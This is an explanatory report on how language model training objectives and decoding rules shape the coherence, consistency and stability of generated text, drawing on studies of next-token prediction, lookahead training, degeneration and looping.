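# How training and decoding objectives shape the coherence of language model outputs

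## What coherence means and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. Chat assistants, coding agents and story generators all produce text by repeating this operation. The output depends on the training objective, which is the quantity developers adjusted the network to improve, and on the decoding rule, which is the procedure that turns the network's probabilities into text. Neither explicitly requires the text to be coherent, yet current models write pages of coherent text. When their output is incoherent, it can be so in several unrelated ways.

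### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond to a word, while text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, three of them in the word *Trägheit* (inertia).

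Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". Given those words, a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the decoding rule selects "all", the program appends it to the phrase and runs the network again on the longer text, which gives new probabilities of 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The loop repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. This procedure is called autoregressive generation. Each token the model produces joins the user's text as context for the next, and the plain loop never changes a token once it has been added. A model can write a correction later, but the mistake stays in both the output and the context.

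At each step, the decoding rule can take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before a random draw, a setting called temperature can sharpen the probabilities (values below 1) or flatten them (values above 1).

The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

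That gives 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, for the two words "all the" after "So long and thanks for". Products of numbers below one shrink quickly. In an earlier draft of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate a probability of 0.000031 for the ordinary sentence "I want English food", using a very simple model that predicts each word from only the one before it. The absolute figure therefore means little, but comparing texts is useful because a normal sentence scores far higher than the same words in scrambled order. A contradiction lowers the score only if the model gives the contradicting word a low probability, which it sometimes fails to do.

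Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at a given step. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidates, and the result is in bits. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a race between eight horses:

- all eight at probability 1/8: H = 3 bits
- one each at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and four at 1/64: H = 2 bits

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts bits into an effective number of options, here eight and four. For "So long and thanks for", counting only the four words listed at each step, the entropy is about 1.75 bits before "all" and 1.02 after it, so the effective number of options falls from a little over three to about two. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average entropy over a whole output and convert it the same way. They call the result the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step,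 and picture generation as a walk down a branching tree. When the branching factor is close to 1, the tree has few branches, and repeated runs from the same prompt will mostly follow the same path.

### How developers train a model

Training usually proceeds in four stages, in the order Jurafsky and Martin give. The first is pretraining, in which developers feed the network running text and have it predict each token from those before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion such numbers, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.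 That is a reasonable continuation, since one exercise often follows another on a page, but it doesn't answer the request.

Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model with the same objective on different text. Developers assemble tens or hundreds of thousands of requests, each with a good answer, and train the model to predict the answer's tokens given the request.

Preference training changes the objective to one based on comparisons between responses. People, or another model, choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because each judgement is relative and covers a whole response, the chosen response can still contain a false claim. In one pair from a widely used dataset, the prompt asks whether ketchup counts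 as a smoothie. The rejected response is just "Yes", while the chosen one falsely claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. A tuned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning, preference training or both.

The last stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which Jurafsky and Martin call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model works on problems whose answers a program can check, and it receives a reward when its final answer is right. In one of their sample problems, Herman feeds his birds a cup of seed a day through December, January and February, and the answer is 90 cups. If the reward depends only on that number, a response that ends in 90 gets it even if the sentences leading there are barely readable. Some checks instead test form, such as whether an essay contains certain keywords or has more than thirty sentences, and these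 do not test whether the essay is correct.

Training thus scores single tokens in the first two stages, then complete responses, and then results. No stage directly scores how well sentences connect, though a person comparing two responses will presumably rate a muddled one lower. A tuned model answers a question with the same generation loop that a base model uses to continue a web page.

### Four properties with one name

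Jurafsky and Martin (2025) define coherence as the relationship between sentences that makes a real discourse different from a random assemblage. They use an example from Jerry Hobbs: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Both sentences are grammatical and could be true, but they have no clear connection, so readers try to invent one, such as a spinach shortage in France. The pair would be coherent if the second sentence instead gave a reason for the journey, such as a conference. Besides these relations between neighbouring sentences, a coherent text keeps to the same people and things for a while, stays on a topic, and has an overall structure, such as a plot or an argument.

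In 1980, the linguist Tanya Reinhart set out three conditions for coherence, which *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) restates. Cohesion requires formal links between sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to an earlier name. Consistency requires that all the sentences could be true in the same world. Relevance requires that each sentence relate to the topic and the situation. Following this tradition, this report uses "discourse coherence" to mean that the parts of a text connect and do not contradict one another.

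Consistency of claims is therefore one ingredient of discourse coherence, but it needs its own name because a text can have all the links in place and still contradict itself. Readers may also be lenient about contradictions. Maimon and Tsarfaty had raters go through 500 short GPT-3 stories sentence by sentence, mark each fault with a reason, and then score the whole story. The final score correlated at −0.81 with the number of cohesion faults, −0.63 with consistency faults and −0.44 with relevance faults. Maimon and Tsarfaty conclude that raters weigh form above content, but the figures support that only loosely. Cohesion faults were also the most common kind, which by itself can strengthen a correlation, and "consistency" faults included clashes with what the rater knew about the world. The stories were also only six or seven sentences long, which left little room for contradictions to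 develop gradually.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on long-form narratives, which models can now extend to tens of thousands of words. The models contradicted facts, character traits and rules of the fictional world that they had established earlier. Errors about facts and time were the most common. The errors tended to fall around the middle of the narrative and occurred in passages where token-level entropy was higher.

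Stability across repeated samples is a property of a model, a prompt and a decoding rule together, rather than of any single text. To measure it, researchers run the same prompt many times and compare the answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. They split a model's error into a part that recurs and a part that varies from sample to sample. The share of the error that varies is the model's error-incoherence.

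Behaviour has goal-directed coherence when each step happens because it leads to the outcome. An agent that searches for a file, opens it, edits one line and runs the tests may be taking each step for this reason, or it may be reproducing the order in which programmers usually do those things. The record of its actions could be identical in both cases.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check an output. Faithfulness is whether written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, and an explanation can be easy to read without being faithful.

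### Hard cases

Four awkward outputs show how far the properties come apart.

| Case | Discourse coherence | Consistency of claims | Stability across samples | Goal-directed coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally is a man, then "she" | In part: the sentences connect | No | Yes, in the error | Undecided |
| One sentence repeated for ever | No: nothing develops | Yes | Depends on the decoding rule | No sign of it |
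| The same wrong answer every time | Yes, if well written | Yes, if the working agrees | Yes | Undecided |
| A good answer, different on every run | Yes | Yes | Depends on what one compares | Undecided |

The first case dates from 2022, when an employee of a company that generated fiction with language models described a recurring fault in GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. The narrator of a short story insists several times that his friend Sally is a man. He then spills milk on his shirt and tells Sally about it, and the text continues with "she said". GPT-3 gave "she" a probability of about 100%. The sentences follow on from one another, but the story is not consistent. Sally is a woman in nearly all the text the model had learned from, and that pattern outweighed the explicit statement a few lines earlier.

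A companion example, in which Sally has no arms, has a different cause. The narrator runs through a park, where John waves hello, then Sarah, then Billy, and then Sally. The pattern within the story made "waved" more likely, but its probability was only 35%, so another draw could easily have avoided it. The pronoun in the earlier example had a probability near 100%, so no ordinary decoding rule would have avoided it. Entropy at that point was almost zero, which runs against the tendency that Li and colleagues report. Flagging high entropy would therefore catch some contradictions but miss the pronoun error.

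A paragraph that repeats one sentence indefinitely fails as discourse because no sentence explains, qualifies or adds to the one before. It can still pass simpler tests. The copies cannot contradict one another unless the sentence contradicts itself, and because they share every word and entity, the paragraph would get a perfect score on a crude measure of topical similarity. Certain decoding rules are known to produce such loops. A rule that always takes the most probable token would also produce the same loop on every run.

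A model could give the same wrong answer every time. In the problem about Herman's birds, it could answer 91 cups in all thirty samples, each time with working that gives February 29 days. The sentences could all be true together in a leap year. The text is coherent, consistent and stable, but the correct answer is 90. Its error-incoherence, as Hägele and colleagues measure it, is zero. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would one with a fixed habit of giving February 29 days, so stability alone cannot establish that there is a goal.

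Variation between a model's answers to the same prompt is often harmless. Thirty requests for a bedtime story should produce thirty different stories. Whether the variation counts as instability depends on what is compared. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues record only which tests each program passes, so two programs that share almost no code count as the same outcome if they pass the same tests. Solving a programming task in thirty different ways is compatible with goal-directed coherence, and may even be good evidence for it. Variation is more troubling when the substance of the answer changes. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected, and a reader who saw only one response could not have known that the others differed.

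The last column of the table is mostly undecided because it depends on what happens inside the model, which two rival accounts explain differently. On the pattern account, the model produces coherent output by applying learned regularities to the context, without using a represented outcome to select the steps. On the goal account, the model represents an outcome, and this representation shapes the steps that come before it.

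## What next-token training requires of a model

In pretraining and instruction tuning, a language model learns to predict one token at a time. One argument for the pattern account concludes from this that the model cannot look ahead, so any coherence in its text must come from continuing the last few words in a familiar way. Whether that follows depends on what predicting one token well requires, whether training produces a network that can do it, and what happens when the network has to continue its own text.

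### The loss and teacher forcing

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a training text, the algorithm takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and it adds up the negative logarithms:

L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the training text continues "So long and thanks for" with "all the". With the earlier probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, the losses on the two tokens are 1.18 and 0.38 bits, which add up to 1.56. This sum equals −log₂ of 0.34, the probability of the two words together. The same holds for a text of any length, because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The sum of the single-token losses is therefore also a loss for the whole text, and its average over all possible texts is lowest when the model gives each text its true probability.

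During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. If the text is "thanks for all" and the model would have written "the" after "thanks for", the context for the next prediction still contains "all". Developers can therefore train on every position of a text at once, because no prediction depends on the model's earlier output. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that teacher forcing is not a separate technique but follows from the training formula, which conditions each token on the true ones before it.

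When a language model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier tokens instead of real text. Some of those tokens may be ones no human writer would have produced, and the model rarely met such contexts in training. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of measuring it that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2019, which is to generate many texts and track the average entropy of the tokens at each position. A perfect model's text would be statistically the same as real text, so the average would stay stable. In practice it rises with position, even for models that predict real text well.

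### How a first token can depend on the ending

In the weakest useful sense, looking ahead means making a choice now that depends on what could follow it. Blondel and colleagues prove that the best possible next-token model does this. Their starting point is an energy-based model, which gives each complete response a single score R and a probability proportional to exp(R). Such a model plainly takes the whole response into account. For any distribution over whole responses, there is exactly one next-token distribution that gives every response the same probability, and this formula leads from one to the other:

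q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here s is the text so far, y is a candidate token, and s + y is the text with that token added. The term r is the token's immediate score. The next-token model exponentiates and normalises q to get its probabilities. V is the log-sum-exp of the scores at the next step, log Σ exp q(s + y, y′), summed over every possible next token y′. It is a soft maximum, close to the best score but higher when several continuations are good. Each of those scores includes the V of the step after it, and so on to the end of the response, where V drops out.

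Take responses of exactly two letters, each "a" or "b", with a score only for the finished pair:

| Response | Final score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| ab | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| ba | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| bb | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

Neither letter receives a reward at step one, so a model that used only r would choose between them at random. But V(a) = log(e⁰ + e³) = 3.05 and V(b) = log(e¹ + e¹) = 1.69, which give "a" a probability of about 0.80 as the first letter. After "a", the letter "b" has a probability of 0.95, so the probability of "ab" is the 0.76 in the table. The first letter is more likely to be "a" only because "a" can lead to "ab", since "aa" is the worst of the four responses.

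This conversion is infeasible to compute explicitly for real text, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, but training on examples makes it unnecessary. About 80% of the responses drawn from this distribution begin with "a", so a model that predicts the first letter correctly already has the effect of V in its probabilities. Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on Transformers, using vocabularies and texts small enough to compute every sum exactly, and found that the next-token model and the energy-based model converged to the same minimum loss. The formula is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, and the optimum of preference training is also an energy-based model.

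The proof concerns unrestricted functions, which amount to a giant table with a separate entry for every context. A real network has to approximate that table, computing both the immediate score and the value of every possible future from the preceding text alone. Blondel and colleagues show that the resulting KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2T times the largest error in q, where T is the maximum length. For 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 10 nats (natural-log units), which is too loose to guarantee much. They acknowledge that the equivalence does not account for how hard it is to find the optimum.

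The theorem also does not establish how a network arrives at the right probability. A table of counts would give "a" its 0.80 without representing the "b" to come. A next-token predictor can therefore make choices that reflect the ending, but this does not support the goal account. Evidence for that account has to come from measurements of planning inside trained models.

### A task where the first step goes wrong

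The best-known evidence that training can fall short of the optimum comes from a path-finding task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The task uses star-shaped graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead out from one start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and names the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path between them.

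For example, suppose one arm runs 7 → 45 → 9 → 31, the other runs 7 → 3 → 12 → 60, and the goal is 31. The edges out of 7 don't show whether 45 or 3 is the right first step. Working backwards from 31 is easy, because the only edge into 31 comes from 9, the only edge into 9 comes from 45, and the only edge into 45 comes from 7. A model could trace the path backwards internally and then write it forwards.

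Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to reduce the loss. When the model has to predict the node after 45, the true path up to 45 is already in its context, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 45 and can ignore the goal. This shortcut works for every node except the first one after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model predicts the later nodes with the shortcut, only the first node provides any signal for learning the backward search, and the model gets that node right only if every step of the search is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning the search from this one signal can take time exponential in the length of the arm.

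Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs for each configuration. All three fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they were only about as accurate as choosing an arm at random. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data did not help. To check for the shortcut, they supplied a randomly chosen first node and let the model continue. Except on graphs with many arms, the model nearly always followed that arm correctly to its end, whether or not the goal was there. A model that fails at this task therefore typically produces an unbroken path to the wrong node.

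Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the task was to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, even models trained from scratch learned it, so the architecture was capable of it. Teacherless training replaced the true path in the context with placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. Most models could not fit even the training data this way, but those that did, on some of the easier graphs, also solved new graphs, predicting even the first node correctly.

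Blondel and colleagues regard this as a failure to reach the objective's minimum, not a fault in the objective. The losses on new graphs are consistent with that view. With two arms, a model that guesses the first node has an average loss of at least one bit on that node, while the correct procedure has none. The trained models had memorised the first nodes of their training graphs, which lowers the loss only on those graphs. Strictly speaking, then, the star-graph result does not contradict the equivalence theorem, but this is of limited help to a developer, who has only a finite training set and gradient descent.

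Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributes the failure on star graphs to too much supervision, because the easy later nodes absorb the training signal. He presents several changes that let standard left-to-right models solve the task. He also finds that the task is hard because it is so small, with a single decision that cannot be broken down into easier ones. That makes it risky to generalise from star graphs to ordinary text, where a model gets many partial clues about what is coming.

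Nagarajan was also involved in two follow-ups in 2025, which suggest different conclusions. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) kept the star shape but used one huge, fixed graph. The model memorised its edges during training, so the prompt no longer had to list them. Training also included full paths to some of the endpoints. The same kind of next-token training now succeeded on endpoints whose full paths the model had never seen, even on massive graphs. The model's internal vectors for the nodes reflected distance across the whole graph, including between nodes that never appeared together in training. This reduced a search over many steps to something close to a single comparison of distances. For the large graphs, training had to include each edge in both directions. Evidence that models reason this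 way in natural language is still mixed.

The other follow-up, *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable to next-token training. It uses tasks with many acceptable answers, loosely modelled on jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but a writer has to think of it before choosing the shoes and the spies. In the simplest task, the model outputs two "siblings" and then their shared parent in a graph it has learned from examples. The natural method is to choose the parent first. With next-token training, the parent is easy to predict from the two siblings, so the model instead learns pair by pair which siblings go together. Nagarajan and colleagues estimate that if each parent has 100 children, this takes on the order of 100 times as many examples as learning to choose the parent first.

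Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored nearly five times as high on the sibling task and the other discovery task when training combined the next-token and teacherless objectives. The next-token models lost points mostly by copying training examples and seldom by producing invalid output. They present this as inefficient use of data, in contrast to the outright failure on star graphs, and expect the gap to shrink with more data. On news summaries, a first test with real text, the larger models gained only slightly in diversity.

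Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same problem. In a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution, the novelist has to decide the backstory first. A model trained on such novels might learn to deduce resolutions from what precedes them without learning to set them up, so its own stories would have arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. They call this a conjecture and say it is hard to test.

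### Do errors compound?

A separate objection concerns generation, and Bachmann and Nagarajan credit it to Yann LeCun, among others. If each token has a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that a response of L tokens contains no error is

(1 − ε)ᴸ

Models routinely produce long coherent texts. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong token made the whole text incoherent, only about 13% of 200-token texts and 0.7% of 500-token texts would be coherent. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be wrong.

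One assumption is that errors occur independently, at the same rate on every token. Suppose instead that a model misreads one question in ten, gets 50 of the 500 tokens wrong in each of those responses, and makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of its responses contain no errors. Many tokens, such as the second half of a name, carry almost no risk of error, while a few determine the rest of the response.

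The formula also assumes that errors are never repaired, but a model can correct a slip in a later sentence, and an outside program can check the text and restart from an earlier point. If nine errors in ten were repaired, the effective error rate would fall to 0.1% and the chance of a sound 500-token response would rise to about 61%. Bachmann and Nagarajan state the formula for a task with exactly one correct response, but in most writing an unexpected word only leads to a different, equally good sentence.

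The reasonable part of the argument is exposure bias, meaning that one mistake can make the next more likely, as the rise in entropy with position suggests. But the contradictions that Li and colleagues found in long stories tended to fall around the middle, which steady accumulation would not produce. Accumulation doesn't explain the star-graph failure either, because the model goes wrong at the first choice. No checking program could recover a correct plan from the model, because it never learned one.

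### Objectives that score longer stretches

Several groups have changed the training objective so that it scores more than the next token. It is hard to tell whether such methods help because the model looks ahead or because it does more computation. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a model that reads possible continuations before choosing a token. It outperformed ordinary Transformers with more parameters on several tasks, but on some of those tasks the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than the continuations.

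In multi-token prediction, the network has extra output layers that predict the tokens two or more steps ahead. The standard version discards these layers after training. Teacherless training goes further and has the model predict the whole response at once. Both methods work poorly in small networks. Nagarajan and colleagues saw little or no gain from teacherless training in a model with 86 million parameters, and they cite earlier findings that multi-token prediction can harm models with around 300 million parameters.

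*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces latent lookahead training, in which the model still looks ahead when it generates text. At chosen positions, before producing a token, the model feeds its internal state back into itself for a set number of steps. During training, the state at each step has to predict the true token that many steps ahead. The states can also influence one another in both directions, so a later one can revise an earlier one before the model commits to the next token. In a Sudoku, a later cell that can only hold 3 may rule out 3 for an earlier cell that could otherwise hold 1 or 3.

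The experiments used two-layer Transformers trained from scratch and compared the method with standard training and with "pause" tokens, which add the same number of positions but no future tokens to predict.

| Correct answers | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | Path questions (ProsQA) | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| Pause tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
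| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

The gap between the last two rows is good evidence that predicting future tokens helps beyond the benefit of the extra positions. But pause tokens run in parallel, while latent lookahead needs many passes in sequence, so Noci and colleagues also compared it with a deeper network. On the small Sudoku, a standard 32-layer model reached 80%, against 89% for the two-layer lookahead model with roughly the same amount of computation. The maze result is weak because the gain over standard training was six mazes out of 200. When the researchers added the method to pretrained models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and on the whole no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead at all.

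Jelassi and colleagues aim directly at exposure bias. In their energy-based fine-tuning, the model writes several short continuations of a real text, each eight tokens long. A frozen copy of the original model converts these, and the true continuation, into vectors of internal features φ. With c for the context, y for the true continuation and ŷ for the model's own, the loss is

‖E[φ(c, ŷ)] − φ(c, y)‖²

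which is the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of the real one. In practice, a continuation earns a reward for resembling the real one and loses some of it for resembling the model's other attempts. The model thus trains on text it has written itself, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is correct.

They compared the method with ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning and with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed all their tests. These are their best results for a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on programming questions:

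| Training | Cross-entropy on held-out text | Feature-matching loss | Solved at temperature 0 | Solved within 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Surprisingly, the first column shows that energy-based fine-tuning predicted held-out text better than training on cross-entropy. It did so even without its optional cross-entropy term, reaching a cross-entropy of about 0.25. In theory both objectives have the same optimum, so the result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning stopped well short of it. Blondel and colleagues attribute planning failures to this kind of gap. On raw code without instructions, however, the two methods had nearly the same cross-entropy (0.499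 against 0.501), although energy-based fine-tuning still solved more problems.

Models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning solved more problems than models trained with cross-entropy, but they became much worse at predicting real text. Some of their translations began well and then drifted into lists of labels for other languages. The cross-entropy models wrote well-formed programs that missed a detail of the request, for example by returning the first number that met a condition instead of the largest.

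Energy-based fine-tuning is slower per update than ordinary fine-tuning, and Jelassi and colleagues have tested it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Eight tokens is only a few words. The improvement in feature matching grew when they measured longer continuations, but these were code, where a program can check the result. Neither they nor Noci and colleagues tested stories or essays, where a contradiction may appear thousands of tokens after the statement it contradicts.

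## Decoding rules and what they optimise

A trained model only supplies probabilities, and a decoding rule turns them into text. The same model can produce a sensible paragraph, an endless loop or gibberish depending on the rule, and each rule in effect has its own objective. Greedy decoding and beam search look for high-probability text. Plain sampling draws from the model's own distribution, and most other rules change that distribution before sampling from it. Developers can switch rules without retraining, so comparing several rules on one model helps separate what the model has learned from the effects of decoding.

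### Searching for probable text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

wᵢ = argmax P(w | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, given the tokens already chosen, but the resulting text can be less probable than another text. Suppose the first token is either a, with probability 0.40, or b, with probability 0.60. Only one continuation can follow a, so that text has a probability of 0.40. Three equally likely continuations can follow b, so each of those texts has a probability of 0.20. Greedy decoding picks b and produces a text half as probable as the one beginning with a.

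Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several partial texts instead of one. At each step it extends every partial text with every possible token, multiplies out the probabilities and keeps the most probable results, up to a fixed number called the beam width. With a width of 2, it would still have both a and b after the first step, so it would find the text with probability 0.40. Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1. An exact search for the most probable text is normally infeasible, but a very wide beam comes close to it.

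Searching more widely for probable text can make the output worse, so probability is not a reliable measure of quality. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed this with OpenAI's early model GPT-2. Given the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search with a width of 32 began a sentence about a published study and then kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a width of 64 or more, two versions of GPT-2 produced no text because the search ended it immediately. Repetition is less of a problem in machine translation, where the source sentence narrows the choice, but when Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used exact search to find the most probable translation in 2019, they often got an empty one.

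The empty outputs occur because a text's probability shrinks as it gets longer. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about one in a million. If the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is about a hundred times more probable than the good one. Random draws from the same model would almost never be empty, because a huge number of acceptable translations share the remaining probability.

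The loops are long, so a bias towards short outputs cannot explain them. However, the most probable sequence can be very different from a typical one. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Human text similarly contains improbable words throughout. When Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each token, it rose and fell sharply in human text but stayed high in beam search text. They also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including random ones, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it runs.

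### Sampling and the unlikely tail

Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigns it, so the result is a sample from the model's distribution over whole texts. With a perfect model, the text would be coherent. But sampling from GPT-2 with the unicorn prompt produced a passage about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor complaining about television reporters.

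Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have too much. If the tail held 2% of the probability at every step, fewer than 2% of 200-token passages would contain no tokens from it. An odd token also becomes part of the context for everything after it. GPT-2 gave its own sampled passages a lower probability than it gave human text.

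Most other rules in common use reduce the tail or remove it. Temperature, written τ, raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P_τ(w) = P(w)^(1/τ) / Σ P(v)^(1/τ)

Temperature sampling is the same as plain sampling at a temperature of 1 and approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches 0. Lowering the temperature makes the tail of unlikely tokens less probable but doesn't eliminate it, and raising the temperature makes the tail more probable.

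Truncation rules remove some tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. A fixed k suits some contexts badly, since dozens of nouns might be reasonable in one place and only one word in another. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which adjusts the number of tokens to the context. It adds tokens in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold p, such as 0.9.

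Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling, which ties the cut-off to the most probable token. It keeps a token w only if

P(w) ≥ p_base × P_max

where P_max is the highest probability at that step and p_base is a fixed fraction, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. When the model strongly favours one token, few others pass. When the distribution is flat, many do.

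These are the probabilities, in per cent, that each rule would give the four candidates after "So long and thanks for":

| Rule | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 44 | 33 | 15 | 8 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 58 | 33 | 7 | 2 |
| Temperature 2 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 48 | 36 | 16 | 0 |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.2 | 48 | 36 | 16 | 0 |

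Truncation began as a practical fix. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for it in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023). They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. But a token with nonzero probability can still contradict earlier text.

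*Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules on a larger scale, using 2.2 million continuations that seven models generated from news, encyclopedia and fiction passages. A separate model measured how probable each continuation was. The paper's diversity score falls when a text repeats runs of two to four words.

| Source of the text | Average log-probability per token | Diversity (maximum 100) |
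|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 50 | −0.55 | 6.2 |
| Beam search, width 3 | −0.72 | 12.8 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −1.20 | 34.9 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | −2.21 | 87.6 |
| Plain sampling | −3.07 | 93.3 |
| Human writers | −2.74 | 93.3 |

Read as a natural logarithm, the human figure corresponds to a typical token probability of about 6%, against 58% for the widest beam. Human text lies between plain sampling and nucleus sampling, far from the most probable text. Garces Arias and colleagues follow earlier work in calling the middle column "coherence", but it measures predictability rather than discourse coherence. A text that repeats one sentence would score very well on it. They compare each rule with the human value when they discuss the results, but their combined quality score still treats a higher figure as better.

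### Reasoning models that loop

Instruction-tuned models loop much less than GPT-2 did, but the problem has returned in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. In one family, the model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and the model with 32 billion looped in 37%.

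Many small reasoning models are students, trained on reasoning written by a larger teacher model. With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. The student looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

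In one case the student had to work out a probability for pairs of letters. It counted the pairings correctly, then got stuck in a loop, restating that each word was a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher the text up to the start of the final loop. The teacher continued it with greedy decoding and made progress, so the text alone did not make the loop inevitable.

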